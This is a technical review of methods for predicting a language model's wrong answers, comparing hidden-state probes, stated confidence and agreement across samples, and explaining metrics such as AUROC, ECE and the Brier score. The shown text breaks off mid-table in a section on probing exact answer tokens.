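# Predicting a language model's mistakes from hidden-state probes, stated confidence and agreement across samples

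## The three signals and how they are scored

Confidence estimation for language models means estimating how likely each answer is to be correct before anyone checks it. Language models write fluently whether or not they are accurate, and their wrong answers tend to look much like their right ones. A good confidence score would let a system withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, search for more information before answering, or pass the question to a person.

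Researchers predict a model's mistakes with three kinds of score. They train a small classifier on the model's hidden states, ask the model how sure it is, or ask it the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. The three scores often differ on the same answer, and studies that compare them do not all rank the same one first. The studies disagree partly because they define a "good" score differently.

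### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, typically three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). The model writes its reply one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

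The program that runs the model can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The same question about the capital of Connecticut can then produce "Hartford" on one run and "New Haven" on the next.

A language model turns text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a twenty-token sentence produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. Only the last layer's hidden states feed directly into the choice of the next token.

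### A probe on the hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a probability that the answer is right. The usual form is linear. Write $h$ for the hidden state, $w$ for a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ for a single extra number:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The dot product multiplies each number in $h$ by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. To find $w$ and $b$, a researcher collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, marks each answer right or wrong and stores one hidden state per answer. A fitting routine then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make $p$ high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. The language model does not change. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the probe has only 4,097 numbers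 to fit.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an output to Anthropic's models that estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They retrained the whole model along with the new output, so the original P(IK) is more than a probe.

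In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a separate classifier on a language model's hidden states, without changing the model itself. They argued that a model needs some internal representation of whether a statement is true to predict what comes next. For example, text that says the sun orbits the Earth will probably go on to call this an old misconception, while text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets. They built a dataset of 6,084 short statements on six topics, half true and half false, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

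Their classifier was a nonlinear network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which makes about 1.1 million weights on a 4,096-number input. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the layer's values, so its success is fairly direct evidence that the layer holds the information in an accessible form. Success with a larger network is less direct evidence, because the network could be doing some of the computation itself. Farquhar and colleagues used a linear probe, a logistic regression (the formula above) on the model's final hidden state, trained on whether the model's own answers were right or wrong.

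Studies all use the word "probe", but they train their probes to predict different things. Azaria and Mitchell's labels recorded whether a statement was true, whoever wrote it. Farquhar and colleagues' labels recorded whether the model had answered correctly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree with one another. Under that labelling, a question on which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as "consistent", so the probe learns to classify it as safe.

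### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A percentage is converted to a decimal, so "85%" becomes 0.85. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced it in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* by finetuning GPT-3 (training it further on new examples). They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses there differ from a person's, so the model could not do well by copying the way people express doubt.

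Each training example paired a problem and GPT-3's answer with a confidence equal to GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. Lin and colleagues concede that this gives some odd labels. For example, the correct answer to 10 × 10 may be labeled with low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

A year later Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that chat models such as GPT-4 could give usable confidence numbers on request, with no extra training. They varied the request in several ways:

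- answer and confidence in one reply, or the confidence in a second round;
- one guess, or up to four guesses with a probability for each;
- a percentage, or a phrase such as "Almost certain", which they turned into a number using a survey of 123 people or the phrase's accuracy on a separate set of questions.

So "verbalized confidence" covers a family of prompts, and a result for one of them need not hold for the others.

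P(True) also involves asking, but it skips the written reply. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of "(A)" as the next token:

$$P(\text{True}) = P(\text{next token is "(A) True"} \mid \text{question, proposed answer})$$

Lin and colleagues trained something very similar a couple of months earlier, called "indirect logit". When a company does not release token probabilities, Tian and colleagues asked the model the true-or-false question repeatedly and counted the replies.

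Verbalized confidence and P(True) can differ for the same answer, because verbalized confidence is text the model writes, while P(True) is the probability it assigns to a piece of text. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) tended to be near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. It improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used a version with such a list as their standard P(True) baseline. This version combines two signals, because the list shows the model how far its own answers agree.

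### Agreement across samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) started this line of work in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, though their aim was to improve a model's answers. They sampled many worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Their explanation was that correct solutions, even when they use different reasoning, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. If that holds, the share of samples that give the most common answer is a measure of confidence.

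Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it down in the simplest form. Take $K$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and let $\hat{a}$ be the most common one. Then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where the bold 1 counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. The same samples can also steady the stated number: Del and colleagues average the verbalized confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer.

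Counting matches works for a number or a multiple-choice letter. It breaks down on sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method puts two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, given the question. A separate, smaller language model makes that judgement, and in a hand check on 300 generations it was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. The probability of a group $c$ is the total probability of the answers in it, and the score is the entropy over groups:

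$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Entropy is 0 when all the probability falls in one group and grows as it spreads out, so a high value is a sign of a possible mistake. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". Treating the three strings as different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which is a much better measure of the model's uncertainty.

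Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to a wide readership in *Nature* in 2024 and added a version that needs no token probabilities because it sets $p(c)$ to the share of samples in group $c$. The grouping can still go wrong. In one of their examples, the samples were split between "1998" and "1 October 1998", and the method flagged the answers even though they did not conflict.

The share-of-samples version of semantic entropy uses the same counts as plain agreement, but it also depends on how the remaining answers are split. If six of ten answers agree, agreement is 0.6 regardless of the other four. Entropy is 0.67 if those four all match each other and 1.23 if they are all different.

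### Ranking answers and matching frequencies

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

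The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

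For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N} \, |\bar{p}_k - o_k|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $\bar{p}_k$ is their average score, $o_k$ is the share that are right, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

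The Brier score mixes the two qualities. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

ECE can be perfect even when confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right and reports 60% confidence in every answer. All the answers land in one bin, where the average score and the share right are both 0.6, so ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and every pair is tied, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the same as chance. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random and always reports 50%.

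Now score the same ten answers by agreement. The model answers each question five times, and its answer is the majority one. Suppose the results come out like this:

| Agreement among five samples | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

For AUROC, each wrong answer earns one point for every right answer scored above it and half a point for every tie. The wrong answer at 1.0 ties with four right ones, which earns 2 points. The one at 0.6 has four right answers above it and one tie, for 4.5 points. The two at 0.4 each have five above and one tie, for 5.5 points each. The total is 17.5 points out of 24, an AUROC of 0.73. Calibration is worse than before. The unanimous answers, scored 1.0, are right 80% of the time, those scored 0.6 are right 50% of the time, and those scored 0.4 are right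 33% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.14. The Brier score is 0.22, slightly better than the constant guess.

The Brier score improves despite the worse calibration, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts explains why. Ghosh and colleagues apply it to language models. Group the answers by score, and let $\bar{o}$ be the overall share right:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

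Reliability is the calibration penalty, similar to ECE but with squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence score can change it. The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence score and approximate when their scores vary.

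| Score on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sample agreement | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Sample agreement, rescaled | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.24 | 0.197 |

The last row replaces 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 with the shares that were actually right, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.33. The order stays the same, so AUROC does too, and the calibration error falls to zero. In practice a researcher would have to learn the replacement values on other questions, since taking them from the test answers is cheating, and the correction would be less exact. Tian and colleagues use a gentler correction, temperature scaling, which adjusts all the scores with one fitted parameter. Poor calibration is often easy to fix this way. Rescaling doesn't help the constant 60%, because it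 gives every answer the same score and so can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Verbalized confidence can get a low ECE in the same way a constant guesser does. Ghosh and colleagues found that it had the lowest ECE of their three signals largely because it clustered near the models' average accuracy. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On one set of 842 answers, their probe's ECE was 0.0500 with 15 bins, clearly worse than verbalized confidence, but 0.0338 with 10 bins, nearly tied with it. Studies also bin answers differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins, while Ghosh and colleagues used bins of equal width.

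The comparisons also use two other measures. Selective accuracy, or rejection accuracy, is the accuracy on the answers that remain after a system drops its least confident ones. In the example, keeping the five unanimous answers raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Farquhar and colleagues average this accuracy over all cut-offs and call the result AURAC. Tian and colleagues report a similar area as "AUC", which readers can easily mistake for AUROC. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) uses the other measure, AUPRC, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of answers above a cut-off that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that are above it. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of right answers. In the paper's question-answering test, that share ran from about 11% to 27% depending on the model, so the same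 AUPRC can be impressive for one model and mediocre for another.

### Before, during or after the answer

Some of these scores can be computed before the model starts its answer. Ghosh and colleagues' probes use the hidden state at the last token of the question, and P(IK) is computed from the same position. Mahaut and colleagues also prompt models at this stage for their confidence that they know the answer.

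The probe is the only one of the three signals that can be scored as the model writes, because every new token produces new hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell proposed running their classifier alongside the output, so that a system could flag a statement or delete it and try again. A natural place to apply the probe is the exact answer token, the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut.

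P(True) can be computed only after the model has produced a complete answer to judge. Verbalized confidence normally comes after the answer too, either in the same reply or in a second round. Agreement requires $K$ complete answers, plus $K$ reasoning traces if the model writes out a long trace before answering.

A score computed from the question alone gives every answer to that question the same value. Semantic entropy does too, even though it is computed after sampling, because it describes the whole set of samples. Such a score can still have a high AUROC across many questions if it separates easy ones from hard ones, and Kadavath and colleagues worry that P(IK) might partly be learning how hard a question is in general. Within-question AUROC removes that advantage by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. Semantic entropy and any question-only probe score exactly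 0.5 on it, since every pair is a tie. P(True), verbalized confidence and a probe on the answer's own tokens can do better because they can differ between answers to the same question.

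## Two comparisons that rank the signals differently

Two studies each scored probes, verbalized confidence and sampling consistency on the same questions, but they ranked the three differently. In 2024, Mahaut and colleagues tested eight models and found that probes did much better than everything else. In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues found that sampling consistency did best, with the probe close behind. Verbalized confidence came last on everything except calibration, where it came first. The two groups trained their probes on different labels and very different amounts of data, and tested them on different kinds of question. These differences probably explain most of the disagreement.

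### Probes ahead on single facts

Mahaut and colleagues used four base models, which are trained only to continue text: Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral (46.7 billion parameters). They also used the instruction-tuned version of each, which is further trained to follow requests.

The researchers tested the models on two sets of facts. T-REx is a collection of 34,000 facts from Wikipedia, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France". The researchers made a false version of each one by swapping in another item of the same kind, such as China for France. PopQA has 14,000 short questions, such as one asking for George Rankin's occupation, and the models got only 11% to 27% of them right. The researchers trained probes on 80% of each set and tested on the rest, which was 13,600 statements and 2,800 questions.

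| Method | Score for a T-REx statement | Score for a PopQA question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Small network on the 24th layer's hidden state, trained on whether statements are true | Same network, trained on whether the model's own answer was right |
| Sequence probability | Average log-probability of the statement's tokens | Average log-probability of the question's tokens |
| Verbalized confidence | Stated confidence, from 1 to 10, that the statement is correct | Stated confidence, from 1 to 10, that the model can answer |
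| Surrogate token probability | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the statement is true | Probability of "Yes" when asked if it knows the answer |
| Consistency | Not applicable | Ten sampled answers, scored by how far they entail one another |

On PopQA, every method except consistency scored the question before the model answered it, so verbalized confidence was a forecast of whether the model could answer. The probe was also the only trained method, and Mahaut and colleagues concede that this gave it an advantage.

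On T-REx, the probes reached an AUPRC of roughly 0.87 to 0.96, compared with 0.5 for random scores. They beat sequence probability by 0.3 on average. Verbalized confidence came close to the probe only for Mistral 7B Instruct. Otherwise, every alternative scored at least 0.1 below the probe.

Instruction tuning made a large difference to verbalized confidence and surrogate token probability. Both always did better on an instruction-tuned model than on its base version, as one would expect of methods that rely on the model following a request. On base models, sequence probability beat both. Models above 40 billion parameters also did better than the 7B ones, except that Mistral 7B Instruct did unusually well. The probes' scores varied much less from model to model.

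On PopQA the probe was again the best method for every model, and the others scored near chance or below it, except on Falcon 40B Instruct. Suppose a system sets its cut-off low enough to let through half of the questions that the model will get right. With a probe on Falcon 40B Instruct, the model answers 48% of the questions let through correctly, compared with 40% for surrogate token probability and 17% for verbalized confidence, which is about what picking questions at random would give. On Mistral 7B Instruct the probe gets 27%, while surrogate token probability, sequence probability and verbalized confidence all get 12%. Even with the probe, then, most of the answers let through for these two models were wrong. These figures need some caution because the row for the base Falcon 40B is identical in the paper's T-REx and PopQA tables, presumably because of a copying error.

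In their introduction, Mahaut and colleagues call verbalized confidence and consistency viable alternatives for instruction-tuned models. Their results support this only weakly. They couldn't run consistency on T-REx because it needs answers to compare, and on PopQA it did little better than chance for most models. Their conference poster describes the other methods' PopQA performance as "barely above chance". Their conclusion is narrower, recommending verbalized confidence or surrogate token probability for judging statements when a probe is impossible and the model is instruction-tuned.

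### New datasets, new wordings, new languages

Mahaut and colleagues tested whether the probes trained on T-REx had learned only the quirks of that dataset. They turned PopQA questions into statements of the form 'The answer to "In which country is Washington?" is "South Korea"', half of them true, and scored them with the probes. AUPRC fell by between 0.15 and 0.31, a large drop, but remained above chance at 0.59 to 0.81. Mistral 7B's probe lost the most and Falcon 40B Instruct's the least.

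They also had Mixtral write ten paraphrases of each statement and question, and kept those that a separate model judged equivalent, about eight on average. Each method's AUPRC barely changed when they used the paraphrases instead. It varied most for the question-answering probes, with a standard deviation of up to 3 points.

The probe's scores for individual facts were less steady. For many facts the score hardly changed with the wording, but for many others the standard deviation across paraphrases was large, up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A spread that wide means the probe rates some wordings as almost certainly true and others as almost certainly false. AUPRC can stay steady despite this because it summarizes thousands of items, so a fact that drops in the ranking under one wording can be offset by another that rises. For someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, the variation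 in individual scores matters more than the steadiness of AUPRC.

The results were similar on translated statements. The researchers translated the T-REx statements into French and Polish and applied the English-trained probes unchanged. The probes' AUPRC was 0.73 to 0.91 in French and 0.61 to 0.91 in Polish. For the Mistral models, verbalized confidence and surrogate token probability fell to chance or below on the translated statements. The rank correlation between probe scores for the same facts in English and French was at least 0.90 in the Falcon 40B models, but between English and Polish it was only 0.35 in Falcon 7B Instruct.

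### The audit of five Qwen2.5 models

Ghosh and colleagues pre-registered their study, writing down their hypotheses, tests and pass rules before seeing the results. They used five small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter base model. Three of the six task tiers test recall, with PopQA questions about the most popular subjects, PopQA questions about the least popular, and SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The other three test reasoning, with grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and easy and hard problems from MATH, a harder maths set.

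There are 30 cells, one for each pairing of a model with a tier. Each cell had 500 questions, split into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. People checked 200 of the automatically graded answers and agreed with 195 of the grades.

Only one of the five pre-registered hypotheses found any support.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Three ways of asking for confidence order the answers similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.60 | Falsified: 0.13, -0.07 and 0.25 |
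| Sampling consistency is the best calibrated signal, then the probe, then verbalized confidence | Falsified: the calibration errors were too close to tell apart |
| Disagreements between verbalized confidence and the other signals follow from features of the question, in the same way across cells | Not supported: the pattern did not repeat across cells |
| A comparison of the 7B base model with its instruction-tuned version | Not testable: the base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels |
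| Probes become informative at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported: yes for recall, no for size |

The third prediction shows how a cut-off can create a pattern. At a threshold of 0.5, Ghosh and colleagues counted 90 cases with low verbalized confidence and high sampling consistency, and only 9 of the reverse. This imbalance is weak evidence that the models hedge too much, because in eight of the nine cells involved, verbalized confidence never crossed 0.5 after calibration, so it could hardly ever count as high. The 90 cases also all came from two cells.

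### How the best-calibrated signal came last

On the full test sets, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.036, the probe 0.037 and sampling consistency 0.043. Each figure covers a different set of questions, because not every signal was usable in every cell. A fairer comparison uses only the 842 test questions, from ten cells, that had all three signals. The models answered 28% of them correctly.

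| Score on the 842 questions | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always saying 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

The last row is a calculated baseline, in which the constant guess has a Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.202. Verbalized confidence lowers the Brier score by 15% relative to this baseline, the probe by 25% and sampling consistency by 28%.

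Sampling consistency has a better Brier score than verbalized confidence despite having twice the ECE, because the Brier score squares calibration gaps. A gap of 7 points adds about 0.07² = 0.005 to the score, which is small next to the gain from separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampling consistency is 0.006 worse than verbalized confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that its calibration is worse because it counts only ten samples, which gives a coarse score that is often close to 0 or 1.

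The low ECE of verbalized confidence also applies only to calibrated scores, not to the numbers the models wrote. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated every signal separately in each cell before scoring it, which pulls the signal towards the model's actual accuracy in that cell. After calibration, verbalized confidence stayed at or below 0.50 in nine of the ten cells. But when asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 87% of the 15,000 responses.

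Calibrating each cell separately probably inflates the resolution of verbalized confidence too. If a signal had no information about which answers within a cell are right, calibration would replace every score with the cell's average accuracy. Pooled across ten cells of different difficulty, the signal would still have some resolution, because it would separate easy cells from hard ones. The rank correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe across the test questions rose from 0.086 before calibration to 0.83 after it, which suggests that this happened. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Some of the 0.032 therefore likely comes from differences between cells, not from information about individual answers. The same applies to the other two signals, though presumably less, since they had more information to begin with.

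### Three ways of asking, three different orders

Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats. Format A asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Format B asked for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to fixed probabilities. The comparison above used format B for verbalized confidence. Format C was a bet in which the model could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a right answer, -2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing.

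The three formats ordered the answers differently. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the bet, and -0.07 between the number and the bet. The orderings would be similar if a model had one underlying level of confidence and merely reported it in different ways.

The models' choices in the bet were inconsistent with their stated confidence. Answering gains points on average when the chance of being right is above two thirds. At 90%, the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 - 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 27% of the time. Some of this may be a failure to work out the scoring rule, which is probably hard for a 0.5B model.

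Crowding near the top of the scale also weakens the correlations, because scores vary little when nearly nine in ten responses are between 90 and 100. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this directly by changing the example scores in a prompt, which mainly changed how widely the model's own scores were spread. Identical example scores made the model's scores bunch together and weakened their link to its token probabilities, while scores that were close but not identical worked better.

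Larger models give much steadier scores when the request for a number is slightly reworded. In *Look It Up* (2025), scores from two versions of the request had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 questions for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on PopQA had similar Brier scores and calibration errors under reworded prompts and different scales, although individual scores can change while the averages stay steady, as happened with the paraphrases above. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a robustness score for verbalized confidence of 0.913 when the confidence request was reworded and 0.986 when only the request for an answer was.

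In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words. The scores moved by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but 4% to 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

So the near-zero correlations in the audit look like the extreme case. They come from small models, and the three formats differ in what the model has to provide, not just in wording. They are still a good reason not to reuse one format's threshold for another.

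### A classifier that never saw the model

Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a TF-IDF bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question, gives more weight to rare ones, and has no access to the language model. If this classifier predicts sampling disagreement as well as the probe does, the probe's success doesn't show that the model's internals hold any information beyond the wording of the question.

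The study defined each probe's earliest informative layer as the first with an AUROC of at least 0.65 at that depth and the next one. On average, this layer was about 7% of the way through the model for recall questions and 28% for reasoning questions. At that layer the probe failed to beat the word counts in 12 of 24 cells, including 9 of the 11 recall cells. Deeper layers did better. Averaged over the recall cells, the AUROC was 0.88 for the probe's best layer and 0.81 for the word counts. The best layer was certain to have some lead, though, because the study kept only cells in which the probe beat the word counts at some layer.

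PopQA may be especially easy for a word-based classifier. Its questions fall into classes such as occupations and birthplaces, and a model may be consistent on one class and erratic on another. A classifier could then predict a good deal from the word "occupation" alone. On GSM8K, where every question is a different short story, the word-count classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and the best probe layers scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

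The evidence for the difference in depth is weaker than the averages suggest. The pre-registered test checked only five depths and found a gap of 13.6 percentage points between recall and reasoning. That gap passed the test's rule but had a p-value of 0.052 in a stricter test. The researchers then checked 21 depths and found a gap of 21.3 points with a p-value of 0.004, but they designed that analysis after seeing the first result. Without GSM8K, the gap falls to 12.6 points.

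### Why the rankings differ

Differences in the text available to the probes don't seem to fully explain the different rankings. The audit's probes read only the question, and probes that read the finished answer generally have more information. But the 2024 PopQA probes also read only the question, and they still ranked first. Only the T-REx probes read a complete claim.

The training label probably matters more. Mahaut and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a question's semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement across samples, was above the median for the cell. A probe trained this way estimates what sampling consistency measures directly, so it would be surprising if it did better. Theirs had 81% of the resolution of the direct measurement, which is quite good for a signal that needs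 no samples when it is used.

Changing the label might not have put the probe first, though. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared probes trained to predict correctness with probes trained to predict disagreement across samples, using Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 models and four question-answering datasets. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds were about equally good at spotting wrong answers. The disagreement probes' AUROC ranged from 2 points lower to nearly 3 points higher, depending on the model. On datasets the probes had not been trained on, the disagreement probes were ahead by 2 to 10 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside it. On those unfamiliar datasets, neither kind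 of probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

The 2024 probes learned from 54,000 statements on T-REx and about 11,000 questions on PopQA, while the audit's probes had at most 300 questions per cell. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model has more than 300 numbers in each hidden state, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 300 questions perfectly, including a random one, and its performance on new questions is much less certain. In the worst case, the 0.5B model on hard maths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on 16 calibration questions and 0.33 on 12 test questions. Ghosh and colleagues advise treating this result as noise. Kossen and colleagues also expect larger training sets to narrow the gap between probes and sampling.

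The audit's conditions suited sampling consistency much better. Mahaut and colleagues tested it only on PopQA, with models that got most questions wrong, and measured it as the average entailment between samples of up to 25 tokens. Base models don't reliably stop after giving an answer, so some of the measured disagreement may have come from extra text after it. Half of the audit's tiers were maths problems, where answers are short and easy to compare. Each sample is also a fresh attempt at the problem, and ten attempts contain information that no probe can read from the question alone. The probes' results fit this, since their best layers averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on recall and 0.79 on reasoning.

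Small measurement choices can also change a ranking when the answers stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared verbalized confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens, which is related to Mahaut and colleagues' sequence probability. Across 20 settings (five open models on four datasets), they kept every answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its probability. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, compared with 0.70 for verbalized confidence. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only switches clear enough to rule out noise. Sequence probability's poor result in 2024 may therefore be partly due to the setup, particularly on PopQA,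 where it measured only how predictable the question was.

Stronger models may produce yet another order. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie, and some mistakes appeared in every sample. P(True) did better than verbalized confidence for Sonnet and worse for DeepSeek. The study did not test a probe because both models ran behind an interface that does not expose hidden states. It is also very small. Sonnet got only eight questions wrong, so each mistake accounts for an eighth of its AUROC, and grading one answer differently could change the figure by several hundredths.

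## Which token and which layer a probe should read

A 50-token answer from a 32-layer model produces 1,600 hidden states, and a simple probe uses one of them. In both comparisons above, the question-answering probes used a hidden state from the question, before the model had written anything. Probes on other tokens can predict mistakes much better, and the improvement is sometimes larger than the gap between a probe and the other signals.

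### The token that contains the answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes at several positions in the same responses. They used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. Their ten datasets included trivia questions, arithmetic word problems, film casts, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Most had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. The models could answer at any length, whereas many earlier studies had pushed models to give very short answers, which leave few tokens for a probe to read.

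Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might name Hartford and then add a few remarks about the city. Earlier probes often used the last token of the response, which in this case belongs to the remarks. Orgad and colleagues proposed the exact answer tokens instead. They define these as the tokens that would change whether the answer is right if someone altered them, ignoring everything the model writes afterwards. They found them in four steps:

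1. If a task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the answer in the response.
2. For an open question, the software searches the response for the reference answer.
3. If the reference answer isn't there, Mistral 7B Instruct gets the question and the response and copies out the short answer. It has up to five attempts, and the result must appear word for word in the response.
4. The researchers drop any question for which this yields no valid answer.

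They trained linear probes at each position on 80% of the training questions, kept the layer that did best on the other 20%, and scored the test questions. The table gives AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on three datasets. Winobias is the set of pronoun sentences. A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a token's probability, and a response with one very low logit contains at least one token that the model gave a low probability.

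| Score | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
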